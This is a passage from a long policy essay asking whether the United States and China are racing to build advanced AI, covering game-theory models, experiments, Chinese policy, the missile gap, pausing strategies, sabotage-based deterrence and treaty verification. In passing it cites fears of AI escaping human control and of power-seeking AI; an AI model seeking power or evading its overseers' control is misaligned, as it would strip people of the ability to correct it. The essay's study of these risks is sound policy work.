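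The second assumption is that a disaster would harm both sides. This is true by definition of the worst cases, such as an AI that nobody can control, but other accidents might mostly hurt the country that caused them. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold in that case, because the fear of losing can still tempt a state to gamble. However, the state no longer has an incentive to win quickly in order to stop a careless rival from causing a disaster for everyone.

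Both sides must also believe in the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries agree about it, and leave disagreement for later work. Using the numbers above, suppose that American leaders put the harm at 30 and Chinese leaders put it at 10. China will then accelerate regardless of what the United States does. The United States would have preferred mutual restraint, but once it expects China to accelerate, it does better by accelerating too. The same happens if the Americans are the less worried side, so one sceptical government is enough to start a race.

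Another questionable assumption in the RAND model is that two racing countries are no more dangerous than one, so matching a rival adds no harm. If a second racer raised the harm from 30 to 50, a country facing an accelerating rival would hold back, because it would get 14 by doing so and only 10 by matching. Anyone who argues that "they will build it anyway" has to show that joining them adds little to the danger.

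All four models also assume that safety work slows developers down. This is plausible for long tests before a release, or for a pause while researchers study an unexpected result. But some safety work makes an AI system more reliable and so more useful. Abraham and colleagues add that a hasty developer could have minor accidents, provoke a public backlash and end up slower. To the extent that this is true, a close rival gives developers less reason to neglect safety, and may even give them a reason to be careful.

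### Experiments and wargames

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in each round of a race. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

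The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. Players chose "Unsafe" about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Players' general attitude to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was imitation. A player's odds of choosing "Unsafe" were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also chose "Unsafe" more often than players who were ahead. This pattern gives the paper its title, but the evidence for it is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices.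 For players who had just chosen "Unsafe" themselves, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the patterns. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't answer the main question, whether people take more risks with a rival than without one. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the formal models mostly cover disasters that harm both sides.

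Wargames come closer to the real setting than mathematical models, which don't capture well how people negotiate, keep secrets and misunderstand each other. The best known is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which participants act as governments and AI companies over several years of imagined progress. In their account of 43 games, its organisers stress that races were destabilising and that good outcomes depended on cooperation. But the organisers wrote the rules and chose how dangerous hasty development would be, so the games are better at showing how a race might unfold than how likely one is. The organisers also had no comparison group that played the same game without a close rival.

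Language models may be poor substitutes for people in such games, though they could play them thousands of times at little cost. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading models play Fernández Domingos and Han's game and found that the models used more extreme strategies than the human players did.

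## Are the United States and China racing to build advanced AI?

American leaders say they are racing China to build advanced AI, and American companies are in a hurry. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The leading American developers seem to feel the most pressure from one another.

In an AI race, each side speeds up because it fears the other will build advanced AI first. But a government can also spend heavily on AI to increase economic growth, and a company can do so to win customers. Deciding whether there is a race therefore requires judging motives in both Washington and Beijing, and outsiders know far less about those in Beijing.

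### What American leaders say

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of its 32 recommendations. The Commission offered little evidence that China had such a programme, and Congress doesn't have to follow its advice. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the White House planned much regulation of AI companies.

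The Trump administration also talks about a race. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, the White House called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). In June 2026 Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played clips of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China was "trailing substantially". That September President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

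These officials don't all have the same race in mind. Some of President Biden's advisers believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar, described a contest for market share, saying that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A government that expects a few months' lead in AGI to decide the future should keep advanced chips away from its rival, but one that wants the world to use American technology has a reason to sell them. Rendall and colleagues cite the approval of H200 sales to China as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing.

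### What Beijing is trying to build

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American officials and defence companies took it as a challenge.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one (in a paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke write that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt it is close.

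Chinese policy documents mostly support this view. The government's main AI programme, the AI+ Initiative, is meant to get industries to use AI, partly to cope with an ageing population. Transformer notes that the initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). China's economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed whole economies but did not let one country dominate the rest. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use rather than a goal to reach first.

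Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, accept that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, but say that it has "by no means de-emphasized" its state-backed pursuit of AGI. They say China supports several routes at once, including large language models, AI modelled on the brain, brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Many leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most promising route. Practical robots and AGI research may therefore be parts of the same effort, and a document about factories could be more relevant to AGI than American readers assume.

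CSET's evidence shows that the Chinese state wants AGI, but not that it is in a hurry or afraid of coming second. The state is backing several routes to AGI, which a patient government might do while it waits to see which one works. A government in a hurry might do the same. The Manhattan Project tried several ways of making bomb material at once because its leaders were in a hurry and didn't know which would succeed.

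Spending is a better guide to urgency. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China offered the AI industry 1 trillion yuan in financing over five years, or about $28 billion a year. Amadori and colleagues treat this $140 billion or so as government investment, but it is bank finance, much of which companies will have to repay. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, cites an estimate that the biggest American technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI that year. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors, plans to invest a little over $50 billion over several years.

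Chinese companies would probably spend more if they could buy more chips, so their low spending reflects American export controls as well as their own priorities. But if China were in a race, its government would probably take scarce chips from many companies and give them to one project. Transformer reports no concerted move of this kind.

Chinese companies also give away many of their best models, and Beijing has encouraged them to do so. This makes much more sense for a country that wants foreign developers to build on its technology than for one that hopes for exclusive control of a decisive weapon. However, China has shown some signs of becoming more secretive. Its authorities have reportedly told leading AI figures not to travel to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information.

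The most important new Chinese statement of 2026 came in March, when the government said in its 15th Five-Year Plan that it would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This goes further than the AI+ Initiative, but "explore" is a cautious word, and the plan doesn't commit the government to one approach. Some companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main objective, and the founders of DeepSeek and Z.ai also say they are pursuing it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts the American focus on AGI with China's competition on several fronts, which Chan elsewhere lists as efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots.

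On this evidence, China is competing hard in AI and wants to keep AGI within reach, but the state is not racing to build it first. A state-run project with pooled chips, or a sudden end to the release of open models, would be good reason to change that judgement. Outsiders might not learn of a secret project for some time, though a large one would be hard to hide because it would need so many scarce chips.

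### Is military spending on AI growing like an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies military technology, opens *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) with "There is no AI arms race." Scholars usually call a rivalry an arms race when both sides increase their military spending or forces unusually fast, each in response to the other, and Scharre thinks military AI does not meet that standard.

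Some of the American figures do look like an arms race. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024:

1.8 ÷ 0.8 = 2.25 times, or about 31 per cent a year

Total military spending grew by only 4 to 5 per cent a year in both countries between 2015 and 2025, but AI spending could have grown quickly without much effect on the total. Scharre said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI was still only about 1 per cent of American defence spending. He thinks the two militaries are really competing over which can learn to use the technology, much of which comes from private companies.

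The test can't be applied to China because Beijing doesn't publish what its armed forces spend on AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company was seeking Pentagon contracts at the time, and his claim is hard to reconcile with the figures for private investment.

Military budgets would also leave out most of a race to AGI, since companies are doing nearly all the work. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the leading developers are not building weapons and that revenue and market share are the best measures of their success. Scharre's test is therefore good evidence against a traditional arms race, but provides little evidence about whether the two countries are racing to AGI.

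Scharre warned that talk of a race could itself do harm, because governments that believe in one may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has since defended trading some safety for speed. In January 2026, according to Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, he announced a strategy to speed up American "military AI dominance". Lawfare quotes him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI reliably does what people want. One government can take this position whether or not the other is racing.

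### How the story spread in Washington

As early as 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

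*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and raise the risk of conflict, even if no race existed. In a Democratic presidential debate in late 2019, Andrew Yang said that the United States was potentially losing an AI arms race to China. A writer in *Foreign Policy* (2019) replied that China's strengths were real but that calling the contest an arms race was wrong and counterproductive.

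People who feared AI also helped spread the story of a US-China race. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces the 2022 chip controls partly to researchers who wanted to limit access to computing power so that nobody could misuse advanced AI. Their concern was general at first, but officials increasingly applied it to China. Several people from CSET and similar groups took jobs in the Biden administration and worked on the controls. Triolo also notes that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, warned in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Amodei later became a prominent supporter of staying ahead of China.

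Many companies have used the story to ask for things they wanted anyway:

- Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.
- Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned in 2024 that it would let China take the lead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for their website.
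- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan. It cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.
- Nvidia argued that America would win by sharing its technology with the world, which for Nvidia meant selling more chips.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. He thinks the argument fails even if only national security matters, because rivals catch up within months and the country is left without the rules. He also finds officials and companies in China using the argument, which suggests that talk of a race is not purely Western.

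Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so the two aren't independent evidence. The list of beneficiaries also doesn't show how much they earned from the story. Palantir, for example, was selling software to the Pentagon long before anyone worried about Chinese AGI. But the companies agreed that China was a threat while asking for quite different policies, which suggests that many of them chose a policy first and then cited China to support it.

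### The case for taking the race seriously

Some people who warn about China sincerely believe that the first country to build very advanced AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. As Amadori and colleagues explain this reasoning, once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, progress will speed up, and whoever reaches that point first will pull further ahead until even a small lead becomes impossible to close. The leader could then use its AI to design new weapons, disable an enemy's computer networks or build a missile defence good enough to make nuclear deterrence useless.

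The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in 2024. He thought a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improved itself quickly, and that a comfortable lead would also give the United States time to make its systems safe. He then started an investment fund that bets on AI's growth and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Critics cite the fund as a reason for suspicion, but someone who sincerely held his views might well make the same investments.

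For people who accept this argument, it doesn't matter much that Beijing is not racing today. Chinese developers are only about seven months behind, and the government could change its mind once it saw what AGI could do. Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepts that AI might at some stage let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He and Aschenbrenner disagree more about whether China is racing than about whether a race could matter.

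In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that electricity, cars and computers made a few inventors and companies rich but spread to every developed country without changing the balance of power. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. He thinks AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if it improved itself extremely fast, in which case people would very probably lose control of it. He therefore sees little reason to fear losing a race if AI is an ordinary technology, and thinks people who expect a sudden leap should worry most about safety.

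Alexander's distinction is too sharp. A lead of several months in hacking, for example, could give a country an important military advantage without any sudden leap to superintelligence. But his argument does count against officials who dismiss the dangers of advanced AI while insisting that coming second would be a catastrophe.

### The missile gap

The missile race of the late 1950s began with a wrong estimate. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October, so Americans knew it could build such weapons, but not how many it was building. In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, American agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. They were estimating what Soviet factories could produce if the government ordered it.

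| Intercontinental missiles | Number |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union in 1961 or 1962, as estimated in August 1958 | 500 |
| Soviet Union, as estimated in September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Soviet Union in 1961, actual | 4 |
| United States in 1961, actual | 40 |

The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, generally gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he was unwilling to reveal part of his evidence, which came from secret flights over Soviet territory. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that there was no such gap. By then the American build-up had strong support, and it continued.

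The Soviet Union later built a large force and caught up with the United States in numbers around 1970. It had other reasons, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis, but the American build-up gave Soviet leaders a real gap to close. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may similarly feel forced to race for advanced AI if Americans keep saying that it is already racing.

Americans know more about Chinese AI than they knew about Soviet missiles, because they can test many of the models. They are more likely to be wrong about China's intentions than about its capabilities. Analysts in 1958 were right that the Soviet Union could build missiles quickly, but wrong to expect that it would. Someone who concludes from good Chinese models that Beijing is racing to AGI could be making the same mistake.

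### Are American developers racing China or each other?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China as a justification. Several American companies have models that rank ahead of the best Chinese model, which supports this view. An American company that was delayed by a month would risk losing customers to its American competitors well before a Chinese company caught up.

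Chinese companies put some commercial pressure on American ones, mainly by offering good models that anyone can download. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say this has already changed how OpenAI and others decide which models to release openly. But this is pressure to share models or cut prices, which is different from pressure to reach AGI first.

A change at Anthropic shows how competition can weaken a safety commitment. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. With OpenAI and Google so close, Anthropic could have a reason to keep going even if every Chinese company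 were years behind.

Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down that summer after safety problems with their own systems. OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026). By 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI had announced a broader pause covering its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

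Neither company waited for Chinese developers to stop first. The two-week pause in August used up only about one-fifteenth of the seven-month lead over China. It was riskier with respect to American rivals, some of which might be only weeks behind, but OpenAI paused anyway. A company that shelves a finished model also loses sales, though it keeps the model and what it learned from building it.

Competition therefore led Anthropic to withdraw a promise about future dangers, but it did not stop either company from pausing when it faced a problem it could see. Both also had selfish reasons to pause, since a serious accident could drive away a developer's customers or bring in regulators. The pauses were also limited. OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week later. No leading American company has tried a pause long enough for Chinese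 developers to catch up, which would be much harder.

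## What does a peer China imply for slowing down, racing ahead or reaching an agreement?

China's general strength means that the United States can't force it to stop developing advanced AI, as it might try to do with a weaker country. That strength does not by itself oblige the United States to race. How long American developers could slow down before China passed them depends on how far ahead they are in AI and how well they protect their models from theft, neither of which can be inferred from GDP or military spending.

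### From a peer rival to a race

The usual argument against slowing down has three premises and a conclusion:

1. China is a peer competitor of the United States.
2. A peer can overtake a leader that pauses.
3. Being overtaken in advanced AI would be very costly.
4. The United States therefore cannot slow down alone.

The first premise is true in the modest sense of "peer", since China can sustain a serious competition, at least in East Asia. But the second premise is about a peer in AI. To overtake a paused leader, a country needs good models, chips and researchers, and being a great power is neither necessary nor sufficient for having them. For example, the Soviet Union was a peer of the United States in the 1970s, when its engineers were copying IBM computers from the previous decade. The argument is stronger if it starts from the fact that Chinese developers are about seven months behind.

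With that change, the second premise is true of a long enough pause. If Chinese developers kept improving at their present rate while every American developer stood still, they would draw level after about seven months. They would probably take longer, because they learn from American methods, train on the answers of American models and rent American chips. A paused leader gives them less to copy. If that halved their speed, the lead would last twice as long:

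7 months ÷ 0.5 = 14 months

Nobody has measured how fast Chinese developers would go with no one ahead of them, so the figure of one half is only an illustration. Even seven months could be too high an estimate if China stole a model. Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in his essay series Situational Awareness (June 2024) that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could steal a finished one. Such a theft would eliminate the lead whether or not the developer had paused, so better security might do more to protect the lead than a few months of faster research would.

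The third premise depends on whether the United States could recover from being overtaken. If China led for a few months in an ordinary technology, American companies would lose some customers and then try to win them back. Being overtaken is a catastrophe only if the new leader can keep its lead or do something irreversible with it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the first country with AGI would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost. CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if the country in second place could still recover.

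Even a very high cost of losing doesn't settle the matter, because racing has costs too. Suppose that racing lowers the chance of being overtaken from 40 to 10 per cent but raises the chance of losing control of the AI from 5 to 15 per cent. Racing is then worthwhile only if:

0.30 × cost of being overtaken > 0.10 × cost of losing control

On these numbers, racing is the better choice only if losing control would be less than three times as bad as being overtaken. The percentages are invented, and people who disagree about racing usually disagree about all of them. But someone who accepts them and favours racing, while thinking that an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, must believe that Chinese dominance would be more than a third as bad as losing control.

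Even if the premises hold, they rule out only a long American pause while China continues. The United States could still pause briefly, put more of its computing power into safety, or seek an agreement under which both countries slow down. If the United States cannot slow down alone, that is at least as good a reason to negotiate as to speed up.

### Would there have been less pressure without a peer?

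If fear of China drives the race, there might have been less competitive pressure had advanced AI arrived between 1991 and 2010, when the United States had no peer. This can't be tested directly, because there is no deep-learning period without a peer to compare with the present one. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, took off in about 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. By then China had already passed Lind's economic threshold for a great power, and it passed the military one a year later.

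Slowing AI development would plausibly have been easier if China had not become a peer. American companies would have had a harder time arguing that safety rules would hand China the lead, and Washington could have put more pressure on other governments to accept limits. But a lone superpower with advanced AI would have had nobody to restrain it, and critics of unipolarity already worry that such a state uses force too readily.

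But other kinds of competition would have remained. In 1998, when the United States was far ahead of every other country, an American company called Celera announced that it would sequence the human genome faster than the publicly funded project. The public project brought its deadlines forward, and the two announced their drafts together in June 2000. AI companies behave similarly. When Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, Google was the rival that worried them.

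The growth of AI also began before Washington worried much about China. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every three to four months since 2012. American fears of losing an AI race began only in 2017. These figures don't measure how careful the developers were, but they suggest that companies can go very fast without a foreign rival.

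A government can also fear a country that is not a peer. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build intelligent computers. Japan was an American ally with modest armed forces, yet the Pentagon soon started its own programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. So without a peer, there would probably have been less military fear behind today's race, but most of the commercial pressure would have remained.

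### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States must reach superintelligence first because the winner will have a decisive strategic advantage. He compares this to the advantage the American-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War, when he estimates its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

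He expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would be as large as the coalition's lead over Iraq. The current American lead over China would be worth much less:

7 ÷ 12 × 10 = about 6 years of ordinary progress

Gaps of that size already exist between American and Chinese weapons such as stealth fighters, and the United States still can't dominate the skies near China. But a lead in AI could apply to every kind of weapon at once, so a six-year lead might matter more in AI than in a single type of aircraft.

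Aschenbrenner thinks the leader in AI could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, and that a few months' lead might be enough if AI made a sudden leap. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods and would be hard even for superintelligence to overcome. No one has evidence from an AI this capable. The case for racing is strongest for people who think both that the leap is fairly likely and that developers could keep control during it, which is an unusual combination of views.

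Aschenbrenner expected China to start late but catch up by stealing American methods and building power stations and data centres faster than the United States. In the decade before he wrote, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought China had a good chance of making enough chips within a few years. Chips remain its main weakness, but the government hasn't yet made the kind of effort he had in mind.

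Rendall and colleagues question what would happen after an American victory. Aschenbrenner assumes that China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, that Washington could then impose its terms without unacceptable losses, and that it would use its power to make AI safe. He fears that superintelligence would let a dictator in Beijing rule forever, but an American president with the same technology could become a dictator too.

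### Spending part of a lead on safety

A lead can be worth having because it allows its holder to stop. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a six-month delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve AI, to make sure that people can trust and control them. Whether a country can afford the delay depends on how far ahead it is and how fast its rival moves in the meantime:

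| Lead before a six-month delay | If the rival keeps its full speed | If the rival slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months behind | Level |
| 7 months | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead |
| 12 months | 6 months ahead | 9 months ahead |

The United States' current lead, estimated at seven months, would cover a six-month delay with only one month to spare, so a small error in the estimate could put the country behind. The lead would not cover a second delay. If the lead were three months, the United States would have to cut the delay short or accept second place. If it were twelve, the United States could take the full six months and still be comfortably ahead.

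American developers could devote compute as well as time to safety. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, they could put half of it into safety research and still have five times China's total for everything else.

A single company can't use the national lead to slow down, though, without losing ground to its American rivals. Suppose that one American developer is 12 months ahead of China but only one month ahead of another American developer. If it pauses alone for six months, it ends up five months behind its American rival, while the United States' lead over China shrinks only from 12 months to 11. The US government has authority over both companies and could require both to pause, which would be far easier than reaching an agreement with China.

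This is the most persuasive plan for people who fear both China and uncontrolled AI, but it depends on the leader stopping. A government that has told voters for years that every month counts will find it hard to pause for six months. It also would not know when to stop, because the dangerous moment may be obvious only afterwards. And if the effort to build a lead provokes China into racing, the lead may be smaller, which would leave less time to pause.

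### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage will deter states from racing for dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety and Schmidt is a former head of Google. If one state seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.

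This idea is attractive because it requires no trust and no treaty. It is also the only position for which general national power matters directly, since deterrence would work in both directions only because China is a peer. The United States could attack a weak country's data centres without much fear of retaliation. In about 2010, for example, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked around a thousand centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. China has several hundred nuclear warheads and large conventional forces, so it could retaliate against such an attack and also threaten American data centres.

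Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threats would be believable. They think cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But they add that a government might take that risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way on the other side, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. It would be dangerous for the two countries to discover each other's limits only at that point. An imminent intelligence explosion would also be harder to spot than the missiles, which were visible from the air, because a training run that is about to succeed looks much like one that isn't.

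### The case against racing

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. The United States would race only if it believed that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that other governments understand this. If those beliefs were correct, China would have strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeded, by force if necessary. A winner would also have to keep control of an AI built in a hurry and prevent the few people in charge of it from taking over the country.

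A state has to get past each of these dangers to win. If it had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each one, and the chances were independent, it would get past all three about half the time:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

This argument works well against people who expect a sudden and total victory, but less well against those who expect a large advantage short of dominance, for instance in hacking. Such an advantage could be worth having even if a rival would not go to war to prevent it. The Chinese government might also fail to notice the danger in time. Rendall and colleagues themselves point out that officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely.

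They name three risks of a race: losing it, starting a war and losing control of AI. The risk of losing is a weak argument for restraint, since a country that doesn't race can also be overtaken. They explain the risk of war in more detail. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis believing that they would win. Governments might also let machines make more nuclear decisions to save time. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to help launch its missiles if its leaders were killed. Taiwan makes these dangers worse, because it produces most of the advanced chips and is already the most likely place for a war between the two countries.

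They consider the third risk the gravest. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. AI researchers are not necessarily good forecasters, but the survey makes the concern hard to dismiss as a fringe view. A race would leave less time for research on controlling AI and make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together.

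Rendall and colleagues do not expect restraint to work for ever, because better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They have more hope for shared safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. It did so because a Soviet accident would also have been a disaster for the United States. The same reasoning applies to an AI that nobody can control. However, in the formal models discussed earlier, a small improvement in safety can lead a cautious state to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

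### Does a peer make an agreement harder or easier?

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see what they could gain by breaking it. In a close race, a country that cheated could win before the other side reacted. On this view, a peer is the worst treaty partner because it is best able to profit from cheating.

The history of nuclear arms control suggests that an agreement can be even harder to reach with a rival that is far behind than with a peer. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed a freeze on the numbers of long-range bombers and missiles. The United States had several times as many missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have kept Moscow in second place, and it refused. Serious negotiations began in 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in land-based missiles. In May 1972 the two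 countries signed SALT I, the first agreement to limit them.

They were still unequal. The Soviet economy was less than half the size of the American one, and the agreement allowed each side a different number of missile launchers:

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile launchers allowed, on land and in submarines | 2,358 | 1,710 |
| Long-range bombers | Fewer, no limit | More, no limit |
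| Warheads on long-range weapons | Fewer, no limit | About twice as many, no limit |

Rivals can therefore reach an agreement without parity, as long as each has something the other wants to limit. China has behaved like the Soviet Union of 1964 on nuclear arms. In 2020 it refused to join American and Russian arms talks because its own arsenal was much smaller. A Chinese official said China would gladly take part if the Americans cut their arsenal to China's level.

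Beijing would have the same objection to a freeze on compute, which would fix the American advantage at perhaps ten to one. It might prefer a limit on the largest training runs, because American companies would reach the limit first. For the same reason, Washington would want something in return. China has more to offer if it is close behind in AI than if it is far behind, so on balance its progress probably makes a bargain easier to reach. But the Soviet Union became a willing partner by building more than a thousand missiles, and a similar route to an AI agreement would involve years of the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

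SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added thousands of warheads in the following decade. An agreement to limit large training runs could fail in the same way if developers found other ways to improve their models.

Checking compliance would be harder too. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, and the two countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Satellites can also find the largest data centres, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for six months, could do the computing that went into DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a government could hide that many in an ordinary building. Inspectors would have a much better chance of finding the hundreds of thousands of chips that the largest projects use, so an agreement limited to those projects is more realistic.

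### How the choices change as AGI gets closer

The right policy may also change over time. CNAS describes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and finally both have it.

While both countries are still some way from AGI, neither would lose much by pausing briefly, and neither has much reason to attack the other. The temptation to attack is greatest when one country is about to build AGI, because the other may think this is its last chance to stop it. Once one country has AGI, it can use its lead to work on safety, and the other will try to copy or steal the technology. When both have it, being first no longer matters. They would then need to avoid accidents and keep crises from escalating, much as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons.

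This suggests that both countries should agree on as much as they can early. But CNAS warns that the phases may have no clear boundary, since AGI may not arrive at a single moment and outsiders may not notice it. A promise to slow down "when AGI is near" would then be almost useless. Negotiators would do better to tie the promise to things they can observe, such as the size of a training run or a model's results on an agreed test. CNAS recommends that the American government track both.

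Its other recommendations include diplomatic talks with China about AGI and an exercise to work out when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building it. CNAS thinks policymakers will have to live with this tension between rivalry and coordination. They might still want to be careful about the exercise, because learning of it could give Beijing a reason to hurry.

### Calls to slow down and talks with China in 2026

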